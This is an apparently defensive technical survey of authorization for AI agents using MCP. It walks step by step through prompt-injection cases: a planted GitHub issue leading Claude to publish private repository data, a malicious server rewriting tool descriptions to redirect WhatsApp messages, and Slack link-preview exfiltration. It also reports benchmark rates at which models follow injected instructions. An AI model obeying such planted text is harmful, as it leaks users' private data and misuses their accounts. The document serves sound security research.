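Anthropic's argument about permission holds for most coding assistants. OX Security found that Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all require at least one user action before the agent can change the configuration. The company objects that users may approve the change without knowing what it contains. That is a fair criticism of the approval dialogs, but it doesn't mean the library's function is faulty.

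The same argument fails for every case in the table. Windsurf didn't ask for approval, and on LangFlow the attacker supplied the command and the operator approved no change. Here Anthropic has to rely on its other argument, that the application's developer should have checked the input. The confused-deputy definition helps distinguish a user starting a program on their own laptop from a stranger running one on LangFlow's host. The user already has the right to run programs on the laptop, so the client gives them nothing new, whereas the stranger has no such right on the host and runs the program using LangFlow's. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* similarly argues that stdio assumes one trusted caller and that a service with several users should use HTTP.

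OX Security goes too far in calling this a flaw in the protocol's architecture. A client has to start a program to launch a local server, and any function that starts programs will start a harmful one if an attacker chooses it. Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server after reading the report, concludes that the technical finding is narrower than the headline. The most repeated figures, 150 million downloads and "up to 200,000" instances, don't measure how many installations let an outsider supply the command. The first counts downloads of software that contains the function, and the second is OX Security's own estimate. The count of 915 publicly accessible LangFlow installations is more useful, because OX Security had demonstrated the attack on that program.

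The company's suggested changes would achieve less than it claims. It says that one change to the official libraries would protect every program built on them.

- **A list of permitted commands.** Flowise had one, and OX Security got around it in a single step, because a permitted program accepted an argument that told it to run something else. The list would have to fix each command together with its arguments. That would suit a web platform that offers ten known servers, but not a desktop client whose users install whatever they find.
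- **A setting that explicitly allows unsafe commands.** Developers would have to type a warning into their own code, which might make some of them think again. It wouldn't stop anyone who copied the line from an example.
- **Manifest-only execution.** The library would start only servers described in a declared list. This would block a command typed into a web form, but someone would have to decide who may add to the list, and Windsurf's agent could edit such a list.

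OX Security's best argument is that "developers are not security engineers". Many separate teams made the same mistake with the same function, and using it gave them no warning. Good libraries make the dangerous choice look dangerous, and the proposed setting would do so with little drawback. ITPro reports that Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio. Cantina, another security company, notes that the MCP project, in its own guidance, treats setting up a local server as a risk of arbitrary code execution and calls for consent and sandboxing. But a developer who uses only the library may never read that guidance.

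Responsibility therefore rests mainly with the applications that accepted commands from strangers, though the library's maintainers could have made the mistake harder to commit. Some responses were also slow. OX Security told LangFlow's maintainers about the flaw on 11 January 2026 and received its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

Some vendors rejected reports because they already ran the commands in a sandbox. OX Security agrees that a sandbox can protect other users' data but notes that an attacker could still use the vendor's machines to mine cryptocurrency or hide the source of other traffic. A vendor can reduce mining by limiting processor time and reduce traffic relaying by restricting outgoing connections, but blocking access to files doesn't help with either.

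### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code includes an optional sandbox for the shell commands its agent runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox limits file and network access, and the user turns it on and configures it with `/sandbox`. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts.

The default limits are stricter for writing than for reading. In manual mode, where the user approves actions, the program can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders, and its file tools need approval to read anything elsewhere. In auto mode, the program can read outside the folder without approval. The user can add folders to the permitted area or, with the sandbox on, block shell commands from reading specific files.

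That second setting matters because a program can do harm just by reading files. Anthropic lists `cat`, which prints a file's contents, among the commands that Claude Code runs without approval. A user who relies only on the write limit may have protected private keys from deletion but not from disclosure.

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that the sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because the program can run commands without a prompt when they can't leave the permitted area. The remaining prompts could also be more effective, since users see fewer of them. The figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

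The sandbox covers shell commands, but a user shouldn't assume that it also covers local tool servers, which the client starts separately. Anthropic publishes the sandbox's underlying code as a separate program, and a user can start an MCP server inside it.

### Containers

A program in a container has its own view of the file system and can't open the user's folders unless someone gives the container access to them. Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, shows how to run GitHub's server this way with Docker, a widely used container tool. The AI application starts the container instead of starting the server directly, and passes it the user's GitHub token as an environment variable. Messages still travel over standard input and output, and Docker deletes the container when the server stops.

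Smithery's configuration doesn't give the container access to any folder on the user's machine, so a flaw in the server wouldn't expose the user's documents. But the configuration doesn't restrict the network, and Docker normally allows outgoing connections. The token also keeps all its permissions. If it can write to all the user's repositories, planted text can lead the agent to change any of them through the server, and the container won't prevent that. The user has to reduce the token's permissions at GitHub.

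An attacker can reach a server on the user's own machine through the text that the agent reads. Smithery describes this local setup as having no network attackers, with the application just passing secrets to a program, which is true of the connection between client and server.

Archestra, which sells software for running MCP servers, recommends stricter settings for every server: no access to the home folder, no outgoing connections except those the user has allowed, and only the environment variables the server needs. A local accounting server under these settings might have the following permissions.

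| Resource | Setting |
|---|---|
| Invoice folder | Read only |
| Rest of the home folder | Not available |
| Network | Only the accounting service |
| Environment | Only the accounting key, limited to reading invoices |

These settings suit a server with a clear, narrow purpose. A server that controls the user's desktop programs can't work inside such a container, and one that compiles software may need to download packages from many places. Each exception gives the server more access, and a user who is tired of error messages may give it the whole home folder. Containers also share the operating system's kernel with other programs, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape the container. The Model Context Protocol guide therefore advises developers to keep sandboxing software up to date.

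### When a folder and a destination are both allowed

Suppose the accounting server in the table is malicious. It can read the invoice folder and connect to the accounting service, because it needs both for its work. It can therefore use a key hidden in its code to sign in to the attacker's account on that service and upload the invoices there. The sandbox allows this because both the folder and the destination are permitted. The read-only key doesn't prevent this, because the server isn't using it.

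Data can leak through any destination where strangers can hold accounts. A coding agent that is allowed to read a private project and connect to GitHub can copy the project to a public repository. A network filter that checks only the site's name can't distinguish the user's account from someone else's. A filter that decrypts the traffic could check the account, but it would then handle the user's credentials.

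The user can limit the loss by giving the server access to fewer files, such as a folder containing only this month's invoices if those are all it needs. The user could also split the work between two servers, one that reads the folder but has no network access and one that connects to the service but has no access to files. But as with the separate web and wiki tools, a misled agent may pass the invoices from one server to the other, and the sandboxes would not prevent this even when working as configured.

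## Why can an agent with correct permissions still be misused?

Sandboxes, scopes and address checks limit what a program can do, regardless of why it does it. An agent can therefore cause harm with genuine credentials and permitted calls when it acts on text that an attacker wrote.

OAuth doesn't cover this case because a token doesn't record why the client made a request. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung explain in *AI Identity* (2026) that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool call also has no verifiable link to the consent or policy decision that justified it, so the tool server can't check that decision.

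In the earlier notation, if a tool server acts only with the user's own rights, everything in Priv(D) is also in Priv(U). In a prompt injection, however, W, whoever wrote the injected text, takes the user's place. W is a stranger with no rights in the user's account, so the rights at risk include everything private that the agent can reach. Replacing a shared service account with the user's own token protects other people's data from this user, but it leaves the user's own data exposed to W.

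### Where a read-only request loses its limit

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) follows an invoice task through a system in which a main agent hands parts of its work to specialised sub-agents.

1. A user authorises the main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The user intends it only to read.
2. The main agent reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
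3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The main agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent and leaves out the read-only limit.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service recognises the caller, but it can't tell that the request began in an email.

The user's intention is lost at step 4. The finance sub-agent is allowed to make payments for other tasks, and this request comes from the main agent, like any other.

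The limit was already weak before step 4, because it existed only in the word "summarise". Surapani and colleagues point out that such a request states a goal, and that nobody has turned it into a list of permitted operations for a machine to check. A single agent with both an inbox tool and a payment tool would lose the limit even without a handover, at step 3, when the model followed the text. For the limit to still apply after a handover, it has to be passed on in a form that the payment tool can check, such as a token without the payment scope. If it is only a sentence in the sub-agent's prompt, the attacker's text can contradict it.

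This path is a worked example rather than a recorded incident, but researchers have demonstrated the same failure on real products.

### The GitHub server

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read a project's issues, which are bug reports and requests, and propose changes through pull requests. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes a test on a user account with one public repository, containing a Pacman game, and several private ones. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to the account through the server.

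1. The attacker files an issue on the public repository, as anyone on GitHub can. The issue contains instructions for an agent.
2. The user asks Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
3. Claude reads the attacker's issue, follows it, and brings data from the private repositories into the conversation.
4. Claude puts this data into a pull request on the public repository, where anyone can read it.

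The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America, even though the attacker never had a token. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the test exploited no bug in the server, and the agent could reach the private data because the server works through the user's account.

The NSA attributes the leak to malicious or compromised tools with blanket access, but Invariant Labs used only trusted tools. An organisation that had vetted every tool would have been just as exposed. The blanket access did matter, though, so the next question is which narrower permissions would have helped.

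| What the agent may do | Effect on the leak | Effect on the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write in the public repository only | Stops it, because the agent can't open the private ones | Allows the request, and a fix for a reported bug. Blocks work that draws on private code |
| Read all repositories, write in none | Stops publication through GitHub, but private data can still enter the conversation | Allows the request. Blocks comments and fixes |
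| Read and write everywhere, but delete nothing | None | Blocks only deletions |
| Read and write everywhere, but in one repository per session | Stops it | Allows the request and a fix. Blocks work across repositories |

The first option fits this task best. A commenter in *GitHub MCP exploited*, a Hacker News discussion, pointed out that GitHub's fine-grained tokens can do this. But the user would have to change tokens when moving between projects, which makes one broad token tempting. Invariant Labs finds token permissions often too rigid and recommends the last option, which is enforced by a product it sells. Its rule refuses any call that names a different repository from those named earlier in the session. The rule has to cover every relevant tool, including any search that returns results from several repositories without naming one.

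Narrower permissions worked here because the attack required rights that the user's task did not. An operator who applied least privilege perfectly would give the agent only the rights its task required, which would stop an attack only if the attack required some other right. In the test, the task required reading one repository's issues, while the attack also required reading private repositories and writing to a public one.

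Suppose the user instead asks the agent to fix the Pacman game with code from a private library. The task now needs to read that library and write to the public repository, so N contains every right needed to leak the library. The task and the attack differ only in which private lines end up in the pull request, and repository permissions can't be set for individual lines.

### How one server can misuse another

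An attacker who controls one tool server can misuse a second, even though the two never communicate, because both servers describe their tools to the client and the same model reads both descriptions.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) tested this with the coding program Cursor, a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server whose only tool offered a fact of the day. After the user approved that tool, the malicious server replaced its harmless description with instructions about the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, it changed the recipient to the attacker's number and attached the chat history it had already loaded.

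The agent never called the malicious tool. A sandbox around the malicious server would have made no difference, because that server only had to supply a description, and the data left through WhatsApp. The WhatsApp server stayed within its permissions, and its operator could not have removed its right to read chats or send messages without making it much less useful.

Cursor asked the user to approve the message, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which a user who relies on a contact list may not recognise. The message field appeared to contain only a short greeting. The user had to scroll right to see the chat history, and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

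A client could stop the switch by asking for approval again whenever a description changes, but that wouldn't stop instructions that arrive in a tool's results. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs removed the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read the message, followed the instructions, and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder because the researchers had to make the text look like part of the server's own output. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

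A malicious server can also collect what other servers return. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), a tool description tells the model to forward the whole conversation when the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The attacker could instead choose a trigger that appears only with valuable data, such as an API key. MCP is designed to give each server only the context it needs, but the model chooses the arguments of a call and can put the entire conversation into one.

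### Allowing a tool and authorising a call

In the GitHub and WhatsApp cases, the agent was allowed to use the tool, but nobody checked whether the particular call was acceptable. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether common software for building agents checks individual calls in this way.

Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability gating" for choosing which tools an agent has. A capability here is a tool the agent can call, not a reference of the kind Hardy proposed. "Per-call authorization" decides whether one call, with its actual values, is acceptable for this user and session. A program that gives an agent a refund tool has done capability gating. Most programs also check that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number passes that check just as a supplier's does.

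The audit covers fixed versions of three sets of public code:

- **LangChain and LangGraph**, related libraries for building agents, look up the tool that the model named, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. A developer can add human approval, but it isn't on by default.
- **LlamaIndex**, another such library, checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments.
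- **Stripe Agent Toolkit**, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, has a list of allowed actions and relies on the limits of the user's API key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other details that the model supplied.

All three libraries let a developer choose the tools, but none checks the values of each call against a policy by default. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a vulnerability, since the libraries leave the check to the developer. The audit doesn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have its own checks.

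Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent with tools for issuing refunds and changing a merchant's payout account, and connected it to a simulated business. In place of a deceived model, the test used a fixed output containing a call to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program written for the study, which blocked it before the tool ran. A companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex.

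ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes four checks, and it treats any error as a refusal:

1. The operator's policy lists the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as an account number, is on that argument's list of permitted values.
3. Any amount of money is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call has a trusted key that prevents the program from carrying out the same order twice.

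The operator has to set the policy, and the model must not be able to change it. If the model could add an account to the list, the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the list too.

| Test | Calls | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared unauthorised calls, with altered names, types and amounts | 48 | 48 |
| Unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal | 29 | 29 |
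| Unauthorised payouts attempted by an agent running on the model Latam-GPT | 10 | 10 |
| Legitimate calls | 10 | 0 |

The prepared calls exposed a fault in an earlier version of ScopeGate. That version refused amounts above the ceiling, but it accepted the special value "not a number" because that value is never greater than anything. The current version accepts an amount only after confirming that it is within the permitted range.

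The zeros are encouraging, but the tests were small, and the same person designed both the tests and the defence. Ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate well how often the gate would obstruct real work. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

The missing check matters more when models often act on such text. In a companion benchmark of 27 models cited by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts, and the averages have no confidence intervals.

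The wording of the attack affected how often models attempted the requested action. With a crude instruction, GLM-4.7 attempted it in 28.3% of trials. When the text presented the same action as a necessary step in the user's task, the rate rose to 100%. Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. Latam-GPT's rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%, possibly because the test setup handled its output poorly. A model that resists obvious attacks may still need an external check.

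Even a perfect check of a call's values can't establish who wanted the call. Suppose a dishonest customer writes a support ticket that leads the agent to refund an order the customer kept. The customer's account is on the list and the amount is below the ceiling, so the call passes. Siu and colleagues argue that whether an action is secure depends on its context, and this call has the same values as a refund the merchant would approve. Lists also can't cover free text. In the GitHub case, ScopeGate could have restricted the repositories, but not what the agent wrote in the pull request. In the WhatsApp case, a list of known recipients would have blocked the attacker's number, but it would also have blocked every message to a new acquaintance.

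Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reach a similar result using different methods. They find that the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, as well as MCP's July 2026 authorization rules, all leave agents open to confused-deputy attacks by default. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The two studies overlap only on LangChain and LangGraph, where they agree.

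Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and refuses any call outside the authority a user has delegated. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it held a broad token. Those were exactly the actions in the sub-agent's task, so the simulation mostly confirms that the broker follows its rules. The simulation used no live model, and both researchers work for a company that sells a related product.

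A confused deputy is an agent that uses legitimate authority in an unintended way. The broker stops this misuse only when it falls outside the agent's delegated task. An attacker who wants one of the permitted actions (1.5 on average) can still get the agent to perform it.

### When two minimal servers leak a secret

An agent can pass data from a server that only reads to one that only sends, as with the separate web and wiki tools. Two servers can therefore leak a secret together even if neither has unnecessary permissions or could leak it alone.

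In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. One server may supply all three, as GitHub's did, or each may come from a different server. An agent with five servers that read private data and four that can send information out has 5 × 4 = 20 routes through which that data could leak. Adding another server that can send creates five more routes, even if its own permissions are as small as possible.

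Some servers can send data out in ways that aren't obvious. Users could limit Anthropic's server for Slack, the workplace chat program, to posting in one private channel. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic's Slack MCP Server Vulnerable to Data Exfiltration*, data could still leak because a crawler fetches any link in a message to show a preview. An injected instruction can lead the agent to post a link to the attacker's site with stolen data in the address, and the preview request then delivers that data to the attacker. The stolen data may come from any other server the agent uses. Anthropic no longer maintains the Slack server.

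Combining data can also reveal something that no single tool disclosed. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that works out a private relationship from a calendar, locations, emails and contacts. They reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits how much an agent may learn in total from calls that are each permitted for the task.

An operator could forbid the agent from sending anything after it has read private data. That would keep one server's data from leaving through another, but it would also stop the agent from sending a contract to the company's lawyer when a user asks.

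### Checking the user's own rights on every call

A tool server can check the user's permissions before running each call. This stops a planted instruction from using a service account to fetch another company's financial records, because the user has no right to them.

Checking each call against the user's permissions doesn't stop attacks on the user's own data. In the GitHub case, the user was allowed to read the private repositories and publish in the public one, so every call would have passed the check. A system that restricts calls by task could refuse some of them if the task didn't need them.

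### Separating reading from acting

Another defence is to keep an agent that reads untrusted text away from tools that change or send anything. Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent that has read such text should lose write access for the rest of the session, unless someone authorises the write again. A developer can also split the work between two agents. For the invoice task, an agent without a payment tool could read the emails and return only the supplier, amount and due date. A second agent, which never sees the emails, would then act on those details.

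The second agent is protected only if the first can't pass on free text. If the first agent writes a summary, the summary can include the attacker's instruction, as it did at step 4 of the invoice path. Limiting the first agent's output to strict fields prevents that, but the values in those fields still come from the attacker's document. A false invoice can put a false amount in the correct format, so the second agent needs an independent record of what the company owes.

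The separation also makes the assistant less useful. People often want an agent to read something and respond to it, and a response to a complaint depends on details that developers didn't define fields for in advance.

### Asking a person

According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the GitHub attack by carefully checking each action. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Consent fatigue makes this more likely. Even an attentive user may not see what they are approving, as the WhatsApp dialog shows.

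Surapani and colleagues recommend a more detailed approval request, used only for consequential actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It would show the operation, all its arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the call. The user could approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. In the GitHub case, the request would have shown that a stranger's issue was leading the agent to put private data into a public pull request, which a user could hardly miss.

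A person can still approve a harmful call whose effect isn't visible. Someone who sees the agent post a link in their own private Slack channel has little reason to suspect that the link's preview will send data out. Surapani and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how many requests are too many.

### Where the check sits

Each of these replies needs a program to make the check, and the program's position determines what it can inspect. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then send an email. A check could refuse both calls without recognising the instruction as an attack, because the user delegated only the right to read the calendar.

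| Position of the check | What it sees when the agent tries to send the email | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | The source of the arguments, and calls that take another route |
| Around the email tool | The outside recipient | The invitation, so it can't tell this email from one the user requested |
| At a gateway in front of the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | The task, so it must refuse all outside email or allow this one |
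| In the program that runs the agents | The task and the sources the agent has read | Calls that bypass this program |
| In the email service | Every request that arrives, by any route | Usually the task and the sources |

Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places, because no single place has both a full view of the task and control over every route.

The example is easier than many real tasks because summarising meetings requires no email. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, sending to an outside address would be part of the task, and the check would have to rely on where the contents came from. The program that runs the agents can record which documents the model read before a call, but it can't directly observe which of them led to the call. If it treats everything the model writes after reading an invitation as suspect, it will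 also hold back the summary the user asked for.

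## Can permissions be narrowed to a single task?

A program that can't identify which text led to a call can still check whether the user's request required that call. The check needs a permission as narrow as the request, such as permission to send this file to this person now, instead of permission to send files. Researchers have built several systems that produce such permissions, and in tests these systems stopped most or all of the attacks. They work best when the request specifies everything the agent will have to do, which many requests don't.

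### One request under three permissions

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the March invoice to Dana, the company's accountant. While looking for the invoice, the agent reads a planted instruction to email the company's contracts to a stranger.

| Permission | What it allows | What planted text can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A standing scope, `mail:send` | Any message, with any attachment, to anyone, until the token expires | Sending the contracts to the stranger |
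| A rule on the tool's arguments: the recipient must be Dana and the attachment must be the March invoice | That message, as often as the agent sends it while the rule is in force | Sending Dana the invoice fifty times |
| A capability for that file and that recipient, valid for one use | One such message | Changing the wording of the message |

The lists of permitted values that Mellafe Zuvic tested are rules of the second kind. A single-use permission is worth the extra work for payments, because making the same payment fifty times would be expensive, while fifty copies of an invoice are only a nuisance.

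*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a service can't narrow permissions to a single task by adding finer scopes. The service would need a separate scope for every combination of recipient and amount. Some values also aren't known when the user makes the request, as in "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". An OAuth extension, RFC 9396, lets a program request permission for exact values, but the user would then have to approve every call.

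### Who writes the permission

Nobody will write the second or third permission by hand for each request, but four systems with published tests produce it in other ways. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes which of a service's existing scopes a task needs. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a developer writes general rules in advance, and the system then issues a token for each call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each request and revise them as the agent works. In PAuth (Sharma and colleagues), each service works out from the request which call to expect.

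| System | Author of the permission | Time of the check | After a refusal | Exposure to untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | A solver selects scopes, and the user approves them | Before each call | The agent gets an error, and the user can revise the request | Such text can shape the plan that the solver reads |
| AgentCap | The developer | Before each call, and again at a gateway | The agent gets the reason and can try another way | The checker compares values from it but doesn't interpret it |
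| Progent | A language model | Before each call | By default, the agent gets the reason and continues | The model that revises the rules reads it, but the checker doesn't |
| PAuth | A language model at each service | When the call reaches the service | The user sees the exact call and decides | Sharma and colleagues intend none |

### Choosing among existing scopes

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan, a list of the calls it intends to make. A solver then chooses scopes so as to

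minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v),

on condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call. Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v permits. The calculation is necessary because scopes overlap. Google Calendar accepts more than one scope for 24 of its 37 operations, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest set overall.

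Under this measure, permission to delete a calendar counts the same as permission to read one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set of scopes is unique. Two sets may have the same score but permit different actions.

Permissions limited to what an agent's plan requires may also be broader than the task needs, because the plan itself may include unnecessary access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

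Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and compared its choices with those of five language models given the same information. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set of scopes for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. MiniScope added between 1% and 6% to the time a request took. Requests that involved several applications took 4.91 seconds without MiniScope, 5.23 seconds with it, and 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

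The solver also found excess permissions in products in use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes for 50 operations when its features needed only 32. It could therefore change and delete mail, although its interface advertised only reading. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

The user approves each new scope once, for the session or permanently. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted for approval on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. No real users took part, so the simulation can't show whether people would read the prompts.

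The tests measured permissions, time and prompts, but not how many attacks succeed. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks for full access to Gmail, and an attentive user refuses. But MiniScope would have allowed the theft of the contracts in the Dana example, because sending an invoice already requires `mail:send`, and Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within a granted scope. MiniScope therefore gives each task the right standing scopes, the first and widest of the three permissions in the table.

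### A token for each call

AgentCap's rules apply to the values in a call as well as the tool. In its example policy for a bank, the agent must have permission to check the balance before it can get permission to send money. The permission covers one call and expires after 30 seconds. The developer has also marked the recipient as protected, so AgentCap looks for it in sources the developer trusts, such as the user's request. If the recipient appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap refuses. If every check passes, AgentCap issues a signed token, which a gateway verifies before forwarding the call.

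The stranger's address in the Dana example would fail this check. Dana's address might fail too, because the user gave only a name. The developer can avoid that by marking the contact list as trusted, but this is safe only if outsiders can't add entries to it.

The token restricts when it can be used more tightly than what it can be used for. It names an action and a resource. In the bank example, the resource covers all transfers from the account, and the token doesn't specify a recipient or amount. AgentCap checks the recipient before issuing the token, so the protection depends on AgentCap's software forwarding the same call it checked.

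An agent can pass a token to a sub-agent, but only for the same action and resource, and without allowing more uses or more time. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, MCP's authorization rules have no equivalent step that narrows permission at each handover.

Each refusal also lowers a trust score, which starts at 0.8, by 30%. After three refusals the score is 0.274, and AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions. This limits an attacker who tries one call after another, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work may be able to stop the agent by provoking three refusals.

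Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which plant instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks across banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks, and they made 51 attack-free cases from its 17 user tasks. The arrows show the change from no defence to AgentCap.

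| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Loss of completed tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

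The security gain is large, and the loss of completed work is moderate but uncertain. On AgentDojo, 3.1 and 7.2 points correspond to three and seven tasks, and each test ran only once. The added time was negligible, with a median below 0.2 milliseconds for every step measured.

The test favoured AgentCap in two ways. First, the researchers wrote the rules while looking at the benchmark task descriptions, though they froze the rules before the test. A developer has to write rules for requests nobody has made yet. Second, the researchers used the benchmarks' own attacks, which nobody had adapted to AgentCap. Some attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o used values the rules didn't protect or fields nobody had labelled as untrusted. An attacker who knew the rules could look for such gaps deliberately.

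### Rules that change during the task

In Progent, before the agent reads anything besides the request, a language model uses the request to write rules for the tools and values the task needs. For the Dana example, it might allow one search for the March invoice and a message to Dana. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose new rules.

A solver then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow no calls that the old ones didn't, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion, and Progent asks for approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates were expansions.

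Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, but a smaller set isn't always safer. Suppose the rules allow Slack messages to anyone, and the agent looks up the user's Slack name in a place where an attacker has planted a false one. A new rule that allows messages only to the false name counts as a narrowing, so Progent applies it without asking for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling updates on AgentDojo, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules.

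| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| The first rules stay in force for the whole task | 2.5% |
| Progent accepts every update | 1.0% |
| Progent accepts narrowings and refuses expansions | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% when Progent accepted every update. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks.

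Most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it had seen any untrusted text. The 1.0% figure is weak evidence about the solver, because in that setting Progent accepted every update regardless of what the solver found. It mainly shows that GPT-4o seldom changed the rules to allow what the attackers wanted. The 0% figure assumes a reviewer who rejects any rule that permits payments to anyone or adds a malicious address. The human testers in Anthropic's experiment were far less reliable than that.

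Of the four systems, only Progent has published tests that include attacks written against it. One attack told the model to allow all tools whenever it updated the rules. Another added a reminder to permit whatever the planted instruction required, and a third used AgentVigil, a program that automatically searches for effective attack texts. Progent accepted every update in these tests too, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. These results are encouraging, but they cover only three of the many methods a determined attacker might try.

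Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested Progent and AgentCap on the same AgentDojo attacks. When not under attack, the GPT-4o agent completed 79 of the 97 tasks with no defence, 76 with AgentCap and 66 with Progent. Under attack, it completed 74.88% of user tasks with AgentCap and 59.64% with Progent, and more attacks succeeded against Progent than against AgentCap. Progent's generated rules often allowed only the values the model expected, so they blocked legitimate calls.

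Progent did worse in these results than in its own developers' tests, and the reason isn't clear. The two teams used somewhat different sets of attacks, and Progent's developers, Shi and colleagues, also added a standing rule that let the agent use harmless read-only tools. The comparison comes from the developers of AgentCap, the rival system, who wrote its rules by hand for these tasks, while Progent had to generate its own. The results support the view that careful handwritten rules obstruct less work than generated ones, but they don't show how either would do on unfamiliar requests.

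### Working out the exact call

PAuth comes closest to the single-use capability in the Dana example. Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't change it.
2. Chase's server receives the text and a description of the available tools. Its language model translates the request into a short program, which the server never runs.
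3. A fixed procedure derives from the program the one transfer that Chase should expect: to the Citi card, for a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance is over $1,000.
4. Citi tells the agent that the balance is $1,200, in a signed message that records where the number came from.
5. The agent asks Chase for a transfer and attaches Citi's message. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates that the payment must be $300.

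If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that exact transfer. An attacker who fully controls the agent can't change the payment without the user's approval, because the agent can't forge Citi's signature.

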